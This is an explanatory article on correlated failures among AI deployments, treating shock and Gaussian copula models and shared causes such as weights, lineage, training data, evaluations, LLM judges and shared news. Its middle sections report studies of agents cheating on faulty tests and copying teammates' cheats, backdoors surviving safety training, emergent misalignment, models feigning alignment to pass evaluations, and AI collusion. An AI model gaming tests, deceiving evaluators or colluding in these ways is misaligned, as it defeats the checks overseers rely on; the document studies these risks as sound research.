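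For x = 10%, Φ⁻¹(x) is −1.28, so the numerator is −2.33 + 0.739 × 1.28 = −1.38. Dividing by √0.454, or 0.674, gives −2.05, and Φ(−2.05) is about 2%. So at least a tenth of a very large pool fails in roughly one year in fifty.

A pool of one hundred is not large enough for the luck specific to each member to average out completely. Vasicek's *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (1991) includes the exact calculation for a pool of any size, which averages the binomial formula over all values of Y. The table shows both the large-pool approximation and the exact result.

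### The same correlation with different tails

| 100 deployments, each with p = 1% | r | 10 or more fail | 50 or more fail | 90 or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 in 13 million | practically zero | practically zero |
| Common shock | 0.099 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| One-factor Gaussian, large-pool formula | 0.099 | 2.0% | 0.028% | 0.6 in a million |
| One-factor Gaussian, exact for 100 | 0.099 | 2.4% | 0.033% | 1 in a million |

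The deployments in the last three rows have the same failure rate and the same correlation between every pair. The total number of failures also has the same average and the same standard deviation, about 3.3, in the shock model and the exact Gaussian model. But the chance of many failures differs between these two models. Ten or more failures are about 24 times as likely under the Gaussian model as under the shock model, while fifty or more are only a third as likely and ninety or more about a thousandth as likely.

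So neither model is always the more cautious choice. The Gaussian model gives a higher estimate of the risk to a company whose staff can take over from five failed systems but not from fifteen, while the shock model gives a far higher estimate of the risk that worries a regulator, if that worry is nearly every deployment failing together.

The difference comes from how severe bad years are in each model. In the Gaussian model, moderately bad values of Y are fairly common and extreme ones are very rare. For a tenth of a large pool to fail, Y must be about two standard deviations below its average. For nine tenths to fail, it must be almost five below, which happens about once in 1.7 million years. In the shock model, almost every year is either ordinary or a total failure. The 99th percentile, the number of failures that only one year in a hundred exceeds, is 4 in the shock model and about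 15 in the Gaussian model.

The chance of a year with no failures also differs between the two models, at about 74% in the Gaussian model and 40% in the shock model. The shock model's figure is close to the 37% under independence. A fairly long record of ordinary years could therefore help tell the two models apart.

A ten-year record would probably not reveal the shock, because the chance that ten years pass without one is 99%. Without a shock, failures are independent, so an analyst who calculated r from that record would get a figure near zero. The example assumes that r is known, but in practice the analyst would rarely have seen the shock, which accounts for nearly all of r.

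The tail also limits how much redundancy can reduce errors. Suppose the 100 systems were models voting on the same yes-or-no question, each wrong 1% of the time. The majority is wrong when more than half of the models are. Turkmen and colleagues prove that, under the Gaussian model, adding voters lowers the majority's error rate only to a floor. With these values of p and ρ, the floor is the 0.028% in the table. With the common shock it would be 0.10%, because voting can't correct an error that every model makes.

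Vasicek tested the large-pool formula against simulated losses on a real bank's 479 loans, which varied widely in size and default risk. The formula fitted the tail of the losses reasonably well, which suggests that it can work for unequal loans. But the simulation generated the loans' returns from fourteen common factors, so the test checked only the formula's simplifications. It did not compare the bell curve with actual defaults, so it could not show whether real borrowers are subject to shocks of the other kind.

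### Why pairwise data cannot settle the question

Better measurements of r would not resolve the disagreement, because correlations between pairs do not determine the chance that three or more units fail together. Chen gives an example with three units, each of which fails half the time. In one arrangement, the third unit fails when, and only when, exactly one of the other two fails. In another, it fails when, and only when, the other two both fail or both work. The table compares these with three independent units.

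| Number of units that fail | Third fails if the others differ | Independent | Third fails if the others agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Two | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

In every column, each pair of units fails together a quarter of the time, as often as two independent coins both land heads, and all the pairwise correlations are zero. Even with unlimited data, an analyst who compared the units only two at a time would conclude that they were independent in all three arrangements. But the chance that all three units fail together is zero in the first arrangement and one in four in the last.

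This is because there are more unknowns than measurements. Three units have eight possible combinations of failure and success, whose probabilities must add up to one, so seven are free. The three failure rates and three pairwise probabilities give six constraints, leaving one unknown. For 100 interchangeable deployments, the distribution of N has 100 free probabilities, and p and r give only two constraints.

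Chen presents this as a classical result. Its practical importance depends on how wide a range of risks the missing information allows. For any three of the 100 deployments in the example, the chance that all three fail could be anything from zero to 0.108%, which is the chance that any given two of them both fail.

*Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) considers every possible joint distribution of defaults among 100 interchangeable borrowers with a given default rate and correlation. It shows that the extreme cases put all the probability on at most three values of N. With a default rate of 1.7% and no information about correlation, the number of defaults in a 99th-percentile year could be anywhere from 1 to 100. Knowing that the correlation is 1/6 narrows the range to between 2 and 55, which is still too wide for most decisions.

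The same method gives the limits for the 100 deployments. The middle row of the next table adds a milder shock, which occurs in about 0.41% of years and gives each deployment a 50% chance of failing.

| p = 1% and r = 0.099 | 10 or more fail | 50 or more fail | 90 or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.03% | 0 | 0 |
| Shock that hits about half | 0.41% | 0.22% | practically zero |
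| Highest possible | 9.8% | 0.44% | 0.13% |

The common shock gives ninety or more failures a probability of 0.10%, close to the maximum of 0.13%. Its probability of ten or more failures is near the bottom of the range. The milder shock makes fifty failures more likely than either earlier model did, and ninety almost impossible. An analyst who expects shocks must therefore also estimate how many deployments a typical shock would hit.

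One objection is that the limits come from absurd distributions. The minimum of 0.03% requires every year to have exactly 0, 9 or 100 failures. The choice may matter less among more natural models. *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk* (Frey and McNeil, 2003) compares four common models with the same default rate and correlation. In all four, a shared condition varies smoothly, and one is equivalent to the one-factor Gaussian model. The models diverged only beyond the 99th percentile, and Frey and McNeil concluded that the choice among them was of minor practical importance.

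That is reassuring for a bank that plans for a one-in-a-hundred year and believes its risks vary smoothly. It is much less reassuring for anyone concerned with catastrophic failures, which lie beyond the 99th percentile, where even these four models disagree. The comparison also didn't include a shock model. In the example, the shock and Gaussian models already disagree at the 99th percentile, where the shock model gives 4 failures and the Gaussian model gives about 15.

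Engineers use several models with shocks in safety assessments. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, compared six such models that make the same predictions about every pair of components. In each model, for any two components, 20% of each one's failure rate came from events that would disable both. For systems with 30 components, the average number that would fail in the first event to disable any of them ranged from 1.24 to 6.0, depending on the model.

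The two ends of that range show the same reversal as the 100 deployments. The figure of 1.24 comes from a model in which components mostly fail alone but an occasional shock disables all of them. In the model that gives 6.0, shocks cause every failure, but each shock has only a 20% chance of disabling any given component. The first model has the smaller average, yet about one in 121 of its first events disables all 30 components, which is practically impossible in the second model.

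### Copulas and tail dependence

Statisticians separate the two ingredients of a joint model, the individual probabilities and the dependence between them, with a function known as a copula. It takes the separate probabilities as inputs and returns a joint one. If C is the copula of the variables behind k deployments, each of which fails when its variable falls below a threshold, then

P(all k fail) = C(p₁, p₂, …, pₖ).

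The copula C multiplies its inputs when deployments are independent and returns the smallest input when they share every cause. The one-factor model uses a Gaussian copula, which describes how jointly normal variables depend on each other. Frey and McNeil use the equation to explain why two models with identical failure rates can produce very different numbers of joint failures. *Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk* (2024) also emphasises that the number of defaults depends strongly on the copula.

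The Gaussian copula is popular because it is easy to fit. An analyst can give each pair of deployments its own latent correlation, much as *The Economist*'s forecasters did for pairs of states. Banks used the copula widely to price bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Its main weakness is that it lacks tail dependence.

Tail dependence measures whether extreme outcomes still occur together as they become more extreme. For two deployments with the same failure probability u, it is the limit of

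P(second fails | first fails) = C(u, u)/u

as u approaches zero. With a latent correlation of 0.454, the Gaussian copula gives a conditional chance of about 30% when u is 10%, 11% when u is 1%, and 4% when u is 0.1%. It continues to fall towards zero, and the same is true for any latent correlation below 1. The rarer the failure, the closer the two deployments come to failing independently.

To see why, suppose the first deployment's variable has fallen to −t, far below average. The second's will be at −ρt on average, because it shares only part of whatever went wrong. To be equally extreme, it would need to fall a further (1 − ρ)t through its own bad luck. That gap grows with t, while the spread of each deployment's own luck stays the same. A very extreme result for one deployment is therefore mostly its own bad luck, and is weak evidence about the others.

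An analyst who fits a Gaussian copula to frequent minor errors and uses it to estimate the risk of rare severe ones assumes that the worst failures are the least shared. This is a strong assumption, and the data on minor errors provide little evidence for or against it.

Other copulas have tail dependence. The t copula divides all the normal variables by the same random quantity, so a small value makes them all extreme at once. Frey and McNeil report that this tends to produce many more joint defaults than a Gaussian copula with the same latent correlations. But part of the increase would show up in pairwise data, because switching to the t copula at the same ρ also raises r.

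The Clayton copula is a fairer test because its single strength parameter can be chosen to match both p and r. In the 100-deployment example, the matched version has a tail dependence of about 4.5%, so the conditional chance of a second failure never falls below that level. Despite this tail dependence, it gives lower chances than the Gaussian copula of fifty or more failures and of ninety or more. The large-pool calculation gives 2.1% for ten or more failures, 0.02% for fifty or more and less than one in ten million for ninety or more.

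Tail dependence between pairs is therefore not enough to produce the failure of a whole pool. Chen makes this distinction by asking what happens to the chance that all m units fail as m grows. Under the common shock, it is

P(all m fail) = π + (1 − π)aᵐ.

The second term soon vanishes as m grows, but the first does not depend on m. The chance that the entire pool fails is therefore 0.108% for two deployments and still 0.100% for a hundred. Under the Gaussian model, the chance is also 0.108% for two deployments, but it falls to about four in a billion for a hundred. Under the Clayton copula, it also approaches zero as the pool grows. Only the shock model keeps the chance above a fixed, nonzero minimum.

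An analyst can add a shock to the Gaussian model without losing its convenience. The parameter ρ then accounts for conditions that vary by degree, and π for events that hit every deployment. Pairwise correlations cannot show how much of the dependence comes from each, so estimating π requires evidence about many deployments at once. Benchmarks can provide this evidence for ordinary errors. On some benchmarks, Chen found more questions that every model got wrong than a fitted Gaussian copula predicted. For severe failures, the only direct evidence would be the few occasions when many deployments failed together.

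## What AI deployments share: models, data, evaluations and services

The 100-deployment example assigned a probability to a common shock without describing what the shock might be. Real AI deployments share several things that could cause one, including a base model's weights, its training data, the cloud service it runs on and the tests it had to pass. A customer can find some of these in a contract, but others are hard even for the supplier to trace.

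*The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report that Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published in November 2026, divides shared causes of failure into concentration and correlation. Cueto (2026) describes both in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*. Concentration means that organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, architecture or decision logic, even if they have no provider in common. This use of "correlation" is narrower than the statistical one, since both kinds of cause raise the failure correlation r.

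The researchers interviewed 50 experts, 36 of them Zurich's own executives. They sorted the risks into four zones, ranging from limited losses that existing insurance can cover to systemic ones whose scale nobody can determine in advance. In its announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), the university said failures could spread across entire industries. But the study did not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out. The study is therefore useful for listing shared causes but not for estimating π or r.

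The table lists the main causes, starting with those closest to concentration.

| Shared cause | How it makes deployments fail together | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | One trigger sets off the same flaw in every copy | The supplier's name, but not always the model underneath |
| Common lineage | Later versions inherit a flaw from an earlier model | Little, unless the developer names the parent model |
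| Cloud services and updates | One outage or faulty release reaches every customer | Outages when they happen, but often not the dependence beforehand |
| Overlapping training data | Models learn the same mistake or have the same gap | Very little, because few developers publish their data |
| Shared evaluations | The same undetected flaw passes every approval | Which tests a developer reports, but not what they miss |
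| Common information | Many systems act on the same false report | Public news, but not private data feeds |

### Identical weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Two deployments with the same weights respond to the same input in the same way, except for differences caused by their instructions, their tools and randomness in text generation. If those differences don't affect whether a copy fails, a thousand copies given the same trigger count as one trial, because either all of them fail or none does.

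Shared causes of failure make a clean record weaker evidence of safety. If 1,000 independent deployments run for a year without a failure, an analyst can be 95% confident that the yearly failure probability is below 0.3%. If the 1,000 are copies that can only fail together, the year counts as one trial, and the upper bound at the same confidence level is 95%.

The clearest example is a backdoor, a flaw that makes a model misbehave when, and only when, its prompt contains a particular trigger. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* cites an experiment in which standard safety training failed to remove one. Every copy of such a model would have the backdoor, and ordinary use would not reveal it until the trigger appeared.

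Most triggers probably don't affect every copy. Vaid (2026) tested one kind of trigger in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that honest code could not pass, and told them not to cheat. The trigger was a shared record showing that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. When the record showed one such cheat, 96% of the copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated too, compared with 86% for gpt-4.1 and 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. In a similar test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

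So the first model came close to the all-or-nothing case, while the trigger affected only a little over half the copies of gpt-5.6-terra, much like the milder shock in the previous section. These rule breaches were more serious than wrong benchmark answers, but they happened in an experiment and were harmless in themselves. Deployed copies have more varied instructions and tools, so they would probably respond less uniformly. They also seldom encounter the same trigger at the same time, unless it is something like a date or a widely read web page.

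### Common lineage

Developers often make a new model from an old one by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of examples) or by distillation (training another model on its outputs). The new model may inherit the old one's flaws even if its name, size and developer differ.

Fine-tuning can also activate a previously harmless flaw. *AI Alignment Strategies* discusses experiments on emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in unrelated areas. Later work traced the effect to representations of "evil" characters that the models had learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If that is right, every model built from the same base model starts with the same weakness, and two companies that fine-tune the base model for different purposes could both activate that weakness. The experiments do not show how often this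 happens in deployed models.

Researchers already treat a model's lineage as a strong influence on its errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examined whether more capable models make more similar mistakes. It compared only models from different developers, because distillation and continued training could otherwise have produced the similarity on their own.

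Lineage can cross company boundaries when one model labels another's training data. Goel and colleagues took 12 pairs of models and trained the stronger model in each pair on the weaker one's labels for 15 language tasks. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. Labels from a model with similar errors therefore seem to do little to remove those errors, though the result concerns ordinary task accuracy in small models.

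### Cloud services and simultaneous updates

In 2024, a faulty cybersecurity software update disabled about 8.5 million devices around the world. The devices belonged to organisations with little else in common. The Zurich report uses this non-AI incident as an example of shared dependence.

AI deployments have similar dependencies. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Risk Symposium 2026* (2026) describes organisations' growing reliance on a few very large cloud and AI providers as a new form of concentration risk. In finance, third parties caused a third of the IT failures in the first annual report under the EU's digital resilience rules, according to a headline on Risk.net's page *Artificial intelligence*. That share covers IT failures of all kinds and does not show how many firms each failure affected, which is the number a joint estimate needs.

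An update to a base model can be an especially direct cause of joint failure, because it can change every deployment on the same day. Providers can limit how many deployments fail together by releasing the update in stages. If 5 of 100 deployments receive it first and a fault appears immediately, 5 fail instead of 100. Staging doesn't help if the fault stays hidden until something triggers it after all 100 have the update.

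The shared dependency that causes an outage is often hard to see in advance. Business Quarter notes that separate AI applications may use the same model or cloud infrastructure, so a company that buys from two suppliers may still have a single point of failure. Zurich recommends that organisations map their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers. Such a map is a sensible first step towards estimating π, because an analyst can't assign a probability to the failure of a service without knowing who relies on it.

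### Overlapping training data

Models with no common ancestor can still share a weakness if they were trained on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses the chance that every model in a set is wrong about the same person. In its theory, a rare group of people may be missing from the training sample by chance, which leaves a model with no evidence to distinguish the group's members from anyone else.

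For example, suppose ten banks each train a lending model on 1,000 past cases. One applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group whose members repay their loans but look risky on paper. A sample of 1,000 cases contains nobody from the group with probability

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37%.

If all ten banks use the same sample, there is a 37% chance that all their models lack this information. If each bank draws its own sample, the chance is 0.37¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

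Collecting more shared data reduces the problem, but the ten banks would need a common sample of 10,000 cases to match the protection of ten separate samples of 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of a joint error to γ requires multiplying the sample by a factor proportional to log(1/γ), whatever learning method the developer uses.

Some errors come from random choices during training rather than from gaps in the data. A developer can reduce these errors by training several models on the same data with different random choices. Cohen and colleagues show that, for one class of methods, the chance that all the models are wrong falls exponentially as the number of models grows. Retraining does much less to reduce errors caused by gaps in the data, because every new model is trained on the same data.

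The theorem concerns models that give yes-or-no answers, and it assumes the training cases are a random sample of the population. Language model developers collect text from many of the same websites, and if those sites neglect a subject, collecting more text from them may not help. Polling firms had the same problem when they all failed to reach the same kinds of voters. No comparable measurement exists for language models, because benchmarks can show that two models share errors but not that shared data caused them.

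### Shared evaluations

A shared evaluation is the closest counterpart in AI to a shared polling error. Suppose many deployments pass the same test before anyone uses them. If the test omits some kind of failure, every estimate based on it will be too low. For deployment i, with true failure probability pᵢ,

estimated pᵢ = pᵢ − b + uᵢ.

Here, b is the part of the failure probability that the test cannot detect, and uᵢ is the error from testing deployment i on a limited number of tasks. Neither testing on more tasks nor averaging over more deployments reduces b. The size of this blind spot can vary between deployments, but it always biases the estimated failure probability downward.

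For instance, a model might fail on 0.1% of the 10,000 tasks in a test. If 0.5% of tasks in actual use are of a kind the test leaves out, and the model fails on 60% of those, its true failure rate is 0.995 × 0.1% + 0.5% × 60%, or about 0.4%, four times the measured rate. Doubling the length of the test with more tasks of the same kinds would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate.

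This is worse than the polling problem in two respects. Polling errors have favoured each party about equally over the years, but leaving a kind of failure out of a test can only make systems look safer than they are. An election also reveals the size of a polling error within days, whereas organisations seldom count their AI systems' failures carefully enough to reveal what a test missed.

A shared test also changes which failures remain. In the example of 100 deployments with a 1% failure rate, about 0.9 percentage points came from private faults and 0.1 from a common shock. Suppose a test lets developers fix nine tenths of the private faults but can't detect the cause of the shock. Each deployment's failure rate then falls about fivefold, from 1% to 0.19%, but the chance that all 100 fail together is still 0.1%. The common-cause fraction therefore rises from 10% to 53%. An analyst who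 still used the old fraction of 10% would estimate the chance of a total failure at about 0.02%, a fifth of the true value.

A faulty test can cause a failure as well as miss it. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents that were not told this. None of these agents had seen another agent cheat. The statement and the faulty test together were a common cause that would have affected any other agents given the same instructions.

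### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models, because human grading is slow and expensive. This works only if the grader can recognise the other model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions incorrectly, and the grader accepts a tenth of those answers as correct. Then 1% of all answers are wrong and undetected. If the grader makes many of the same mistakes as the model and accepts half of the wrong answers, the figure is 5%.

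Goel and colleagues tested whether judge models favour models that resemble them. They selected 8,707 hard questions and put each one to 39 models in both multiple-choice and open form. The multiple-choice questions had known correct answers, so the researchers could reliably measure each model's accuracy. They also used this form to measure how much more each model's answers agreed with a judge's than the two models' accuracies alone would produce. In the open form, nine judge models marked each written answer right or wrong without seeing the correct one.

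All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, but on the multiple-choice questions Qwen2.5-7B got 41% correct and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. The judges also favored similar models from other families, so excluding a judge's own family from a ranking would not remove the bias.

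Good models may resemble good judges simply because both are often right, so Goel and colleagues compared models after allowing for differences in accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges but remained statistically significant for all of them. This adjustment may not remove the whole effect of ability, because accuracy on multiple-choice questions is an imperfect guide to accuracy in written answers. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. An experiment would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

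The results concern benchmark answers from open models that are now far behind the best systems, and it is unclear whether the bias has since grown or shrunk. Similarity mattered more for the smaller judges, which suggests it may matter less for current ones. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable, which would make a shared blind spot more likely.

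Human reviewers may not be independent either. In the essay *The Flattening*, Hatmi (2026) argues that employees who defer to an AI system when it is wrong all make the same mistake. An organisation's average decision may then improve while its rare, extreme losses get worse. Insurers who price these risks may share this problem. In *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, Blier-Wong (2026) notes that insurers who reuse the same models come to depend on the same predictions.

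### Safety techniques with the same weaknesses

Developers also rely on several training methods to prevent severe failures. In the earlier example, ten safety techniques gave either enormous protection or almost none, depending on whether they failed for the same reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies*, published in October 2025, examines seven real techniques for such shared failures by considering whether each would still work under seven adverse conditions.

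The conditions are that:

- the technique costs more than developers are willing to pay
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned with human goals
- AI systems collude with each other
- narrow fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment
- judging a task is not much easier than doing it
- models behave well in training but dangerously in new situations.

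The three techniques that are easiest to adopt share almost all their weaknesses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour, is vulnerable to five of the conditions. Two related methods, one that replaces the human ratings with an AI system's and one that trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels, are vulnerable to the same five and also to collusion. All three fit into the usual way of training language models and depend on judging being easier than doing, so combining them adds less protection than combining three techniques with unrelated weaknesses would.

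Other combinations, such as AI debate and representation engineering, look better in theory. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity directly, is vulnerable to such pretence but not to most of the conditions that make debate fail. Dangerous behaviour in new situations is the only condition clearly marked as a threat to both, and it threatens six of the seven techniques. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

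This analysis concerns severe failures, but it rests on theoretical argument, not failure data. Each adverse condition is a possible common shock to the safeguards, and nobody knows its probability. Two techniques that share five weaknesses may therefore be safer together than two that share one, if the condition that exposes that one is much more likely to occur. Some of the judgements are also unsettled. For iterated amplification, a method in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, the paper's summary table lists no weakness to deception or collusion, but its text describes both as possible problems.

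Pretended alignment is especially damaging because it defeats evaluations as well as training. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would pass those tests, and so would all its copies, so a hundred good results would be no more reassuring than one.

### A common information environment

Deployments with different models, data and tests may still read the same news. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated financial markets, where they could set an asset's true value and see whether AI traders moved the price towards it.

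The researchers first measured how similarly different models behave. Seven models each responded to 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between price and true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, the researchers estimated how much of its trading the price gap explained and subtracted that part. They then correlated the remainder across all 21 pairs of models.

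The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more alike their remaining behaviour was. Because of the shared part, averaging more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. This is the same kind of floor as in the polling example, and it means that any number of these models is worth at most about two independent ones.

Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more providers does not address the main source of the correlation. The evidence for this is weak. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them contain only three same-company pairs, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

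The correlations can also reflect sensible behaviour that models share, as well as shared errors. If two models both react sensibly to an analyst's warning, the calculation counts that as shared behaviour because the price gap doesn't explain it. Weaker models may look less alike partly because they react more erratically.

The trading runs tested whether shared behaviour helps or harms a market. Over 100 rounds, the asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. Each market contained copies of one AI model, traders who bought and sold at random, or a mixture of the two. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers measured tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

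When the AI traders had accurate information, tracking error fell steadily as they replaced the random traders, because they all bought when the asset was underpriced and sold when it was overpriced. In markets with only AI traders, the error was between about 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments in each round, all saying that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. Tracking error now rose with the share of AI traders, and in an all-AI market it was five to seven times as high as in one with only random traders. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction with ordinary mixed commentary, but with the false comments only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

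An analyst whose records came from periods of accurate information would see only the benefit of agreement among the AI traders, and would have no reason to expect them to do worse than random traders.

Ross and colleagues explain the effect by dividing each agent's unexplained behaviour into three independent parts: one common to all agents, one common to a family of models and one private to the agent. If their variances are σ_p², σ_a² and σ_ξ², then

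correlation within a family = (σ_p² + σ_a²) / (σ_p² + σ_a² + σ_ξ²)

correlation between families = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_a² + σ_ξ²).

If the three variances are equal, the correlation is 2/3 within a family and 1/3 between families. Mixing families removes the contribution of σ_a² to the correlation between them but not that of σ_p², much as polling in different regions does not remove the national error. False information that reaches every agent increases σ_p².

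All three models performed badly under the misinformation, which suggests that switching to another model would have given little protection. But each market contained only one AI model, so the experiment did not test a mixture directly. The commentary was also unusually forceful, because it was unanimous and told agents how to trade. The five- to sevenfold increase is evidence that a shared false signal can reverse the benefit of AI traders, but it is less useful as an estimate for real markets, which have many assets and traders who adapt.

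### Failures that spread between agents

The false comments in the market experiment were a common cause, because every agent received them from outside. Vaid tested contagion in 12 networks of 256 agents, all running gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent worked on a programming problem with a faulty test and could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code.

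Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This gap alone would not prove contagion, because all the agents had the same weights and faced the same faulty test. But when Vaid put agents in teams of 256 with no earlier work to look at, only 2 of 159 cheated. Those agents had the same weights and test too, so these common causes produced almost no cheating by themselves.

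The timing also suggests contagion rather than a common shock, which would have affected all the agents at once. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Incident records that include the order of failures could help investigators make the same distinction outside the laboratory.

When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. Detecting cheating was less effective at preventing it. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

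Contagion and common causes can also reinforce each other. The cheating spread because the agents shared a model that was likely to copy it. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's smaller tests, so in a network of its copies the cheating might have stopped at the first neighbour. Cheating also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents in the gpt-5.6-luna networks cheated when they moved on to a second programming problem.

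## Measuring how often two models make the same errors

Outsiders can rarely trace what two models share, but they can check whether the models get the same questions wrong. Most of the evidence concerns wrong benchmark answers rather than severe failures in deployment.

### Four measures from one table of answers

The raw data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. In this invented example, two models answer ten questions with four options each. Wrong answers are in bold.

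| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | C | B | D | A | B | C | D | B | A |
| Model 1 | A | C | B | D | A | B | **A** | **B** | **D** | **C** |
| Model 2 | A | C | B | D | A | **D** | C | **B** | **D** | **B** |

Each model misses four questions, so p is 40% for both. They both miss questions 8, 9 and 10, and they choose the same wrong option on 8 and 9.

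Agreement when both are wrong is the share of jointly missed questions on which the two models choose the same wrong option. Here it is 2/3. If each model picked at random among the three wrong options, it would be 1/3.

Failure correlation, r, uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Both models fail on 30% of the questions, compared with 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% if their failures were independent, so

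r = (0.30 − 0.16) / (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.58.

These two measures can differ widely for the same pair of models. Two models may seldom miss the same question but always choose the same wrong option when they do. Joint failure risk depends on how often both are wrong, which follows from p and r. Agreement when both are wrong matters more to someone who compares two models' answers to catch mistakes, because comparing them won't reveal identical wrong answers. On yes-or-no questions, this agreement is always 100% because there is only one wrong answer.

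The latent correlation, ρ, is the value at which the one-factor Gaussian model reproduces the observed joint failure rate. In this example, ρ is about 0.80. Many papers also use ρ for the ordinary correlation, which is 0.58 here, so readers need to check which one a paper reports.

Goel and colleagues created a measure of chance-adjusted agreement called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It compares how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

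CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The two models give the same answer to seven of the ten questions. Independent models would both be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/3 = 5.3%. Expected agreement is therefore 41.3%, and CAPA is (0.70 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413), or 0.49. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would.

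The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. If one model splits its probability 51 to 49 between two options and another splits it 49 to 51, their top choices differ, but their CAPA score is almost the same as if their choices had matched.

### Errors shared by more than 350 models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards, one run by HuggingFace, a site that hosts open models, and the other, HELM, run by Stanford University. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs by hand and defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and theirs.

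| | HuggingFace | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Items | 12,032 questions | 14,042 questions | 1,800 combinations |
| Measure | Agreement when both wrong | Agreement when both wrong | Correlation between errors |
| Typical pair | 42.3% | 60% | about 0.65 |
| Chance baseline | 12.7% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Effect of same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02, not significant |
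| Effect of same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data | no data |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points | +0.09 |

Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both err and choose at random would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time. Most HuggingFace questions have nine wrong options, so random choices would match less often. All the HuggingFace pairs and 97.5% of the HELM pairs agreed more often than chance would predict.

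The effects in the last three rows come from regressions that hold the other listed features constant. On HELM, accuracy mattered much more than a shared company. On HuggingFace, where many models are fine-tuned versions of others, a shared company or architecture mattered more. The 60,726 HuggingFace pairs come from only 349 models, so these effects are less certain than they would be with that many independent pairs.

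The 60% figure leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it is not a joint failure rate. On each leaderboard, both models in a typical pair gave the same wrong answer to about 24% of the questions that at least one of them missed, which is closer to a joint failure rate.

Among the HELM models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 stood out. Both missed about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. Chance cannot explain agreement on about 3,000 errors, so the models probably share a lineage, unless the leaderboard's records are wrong.

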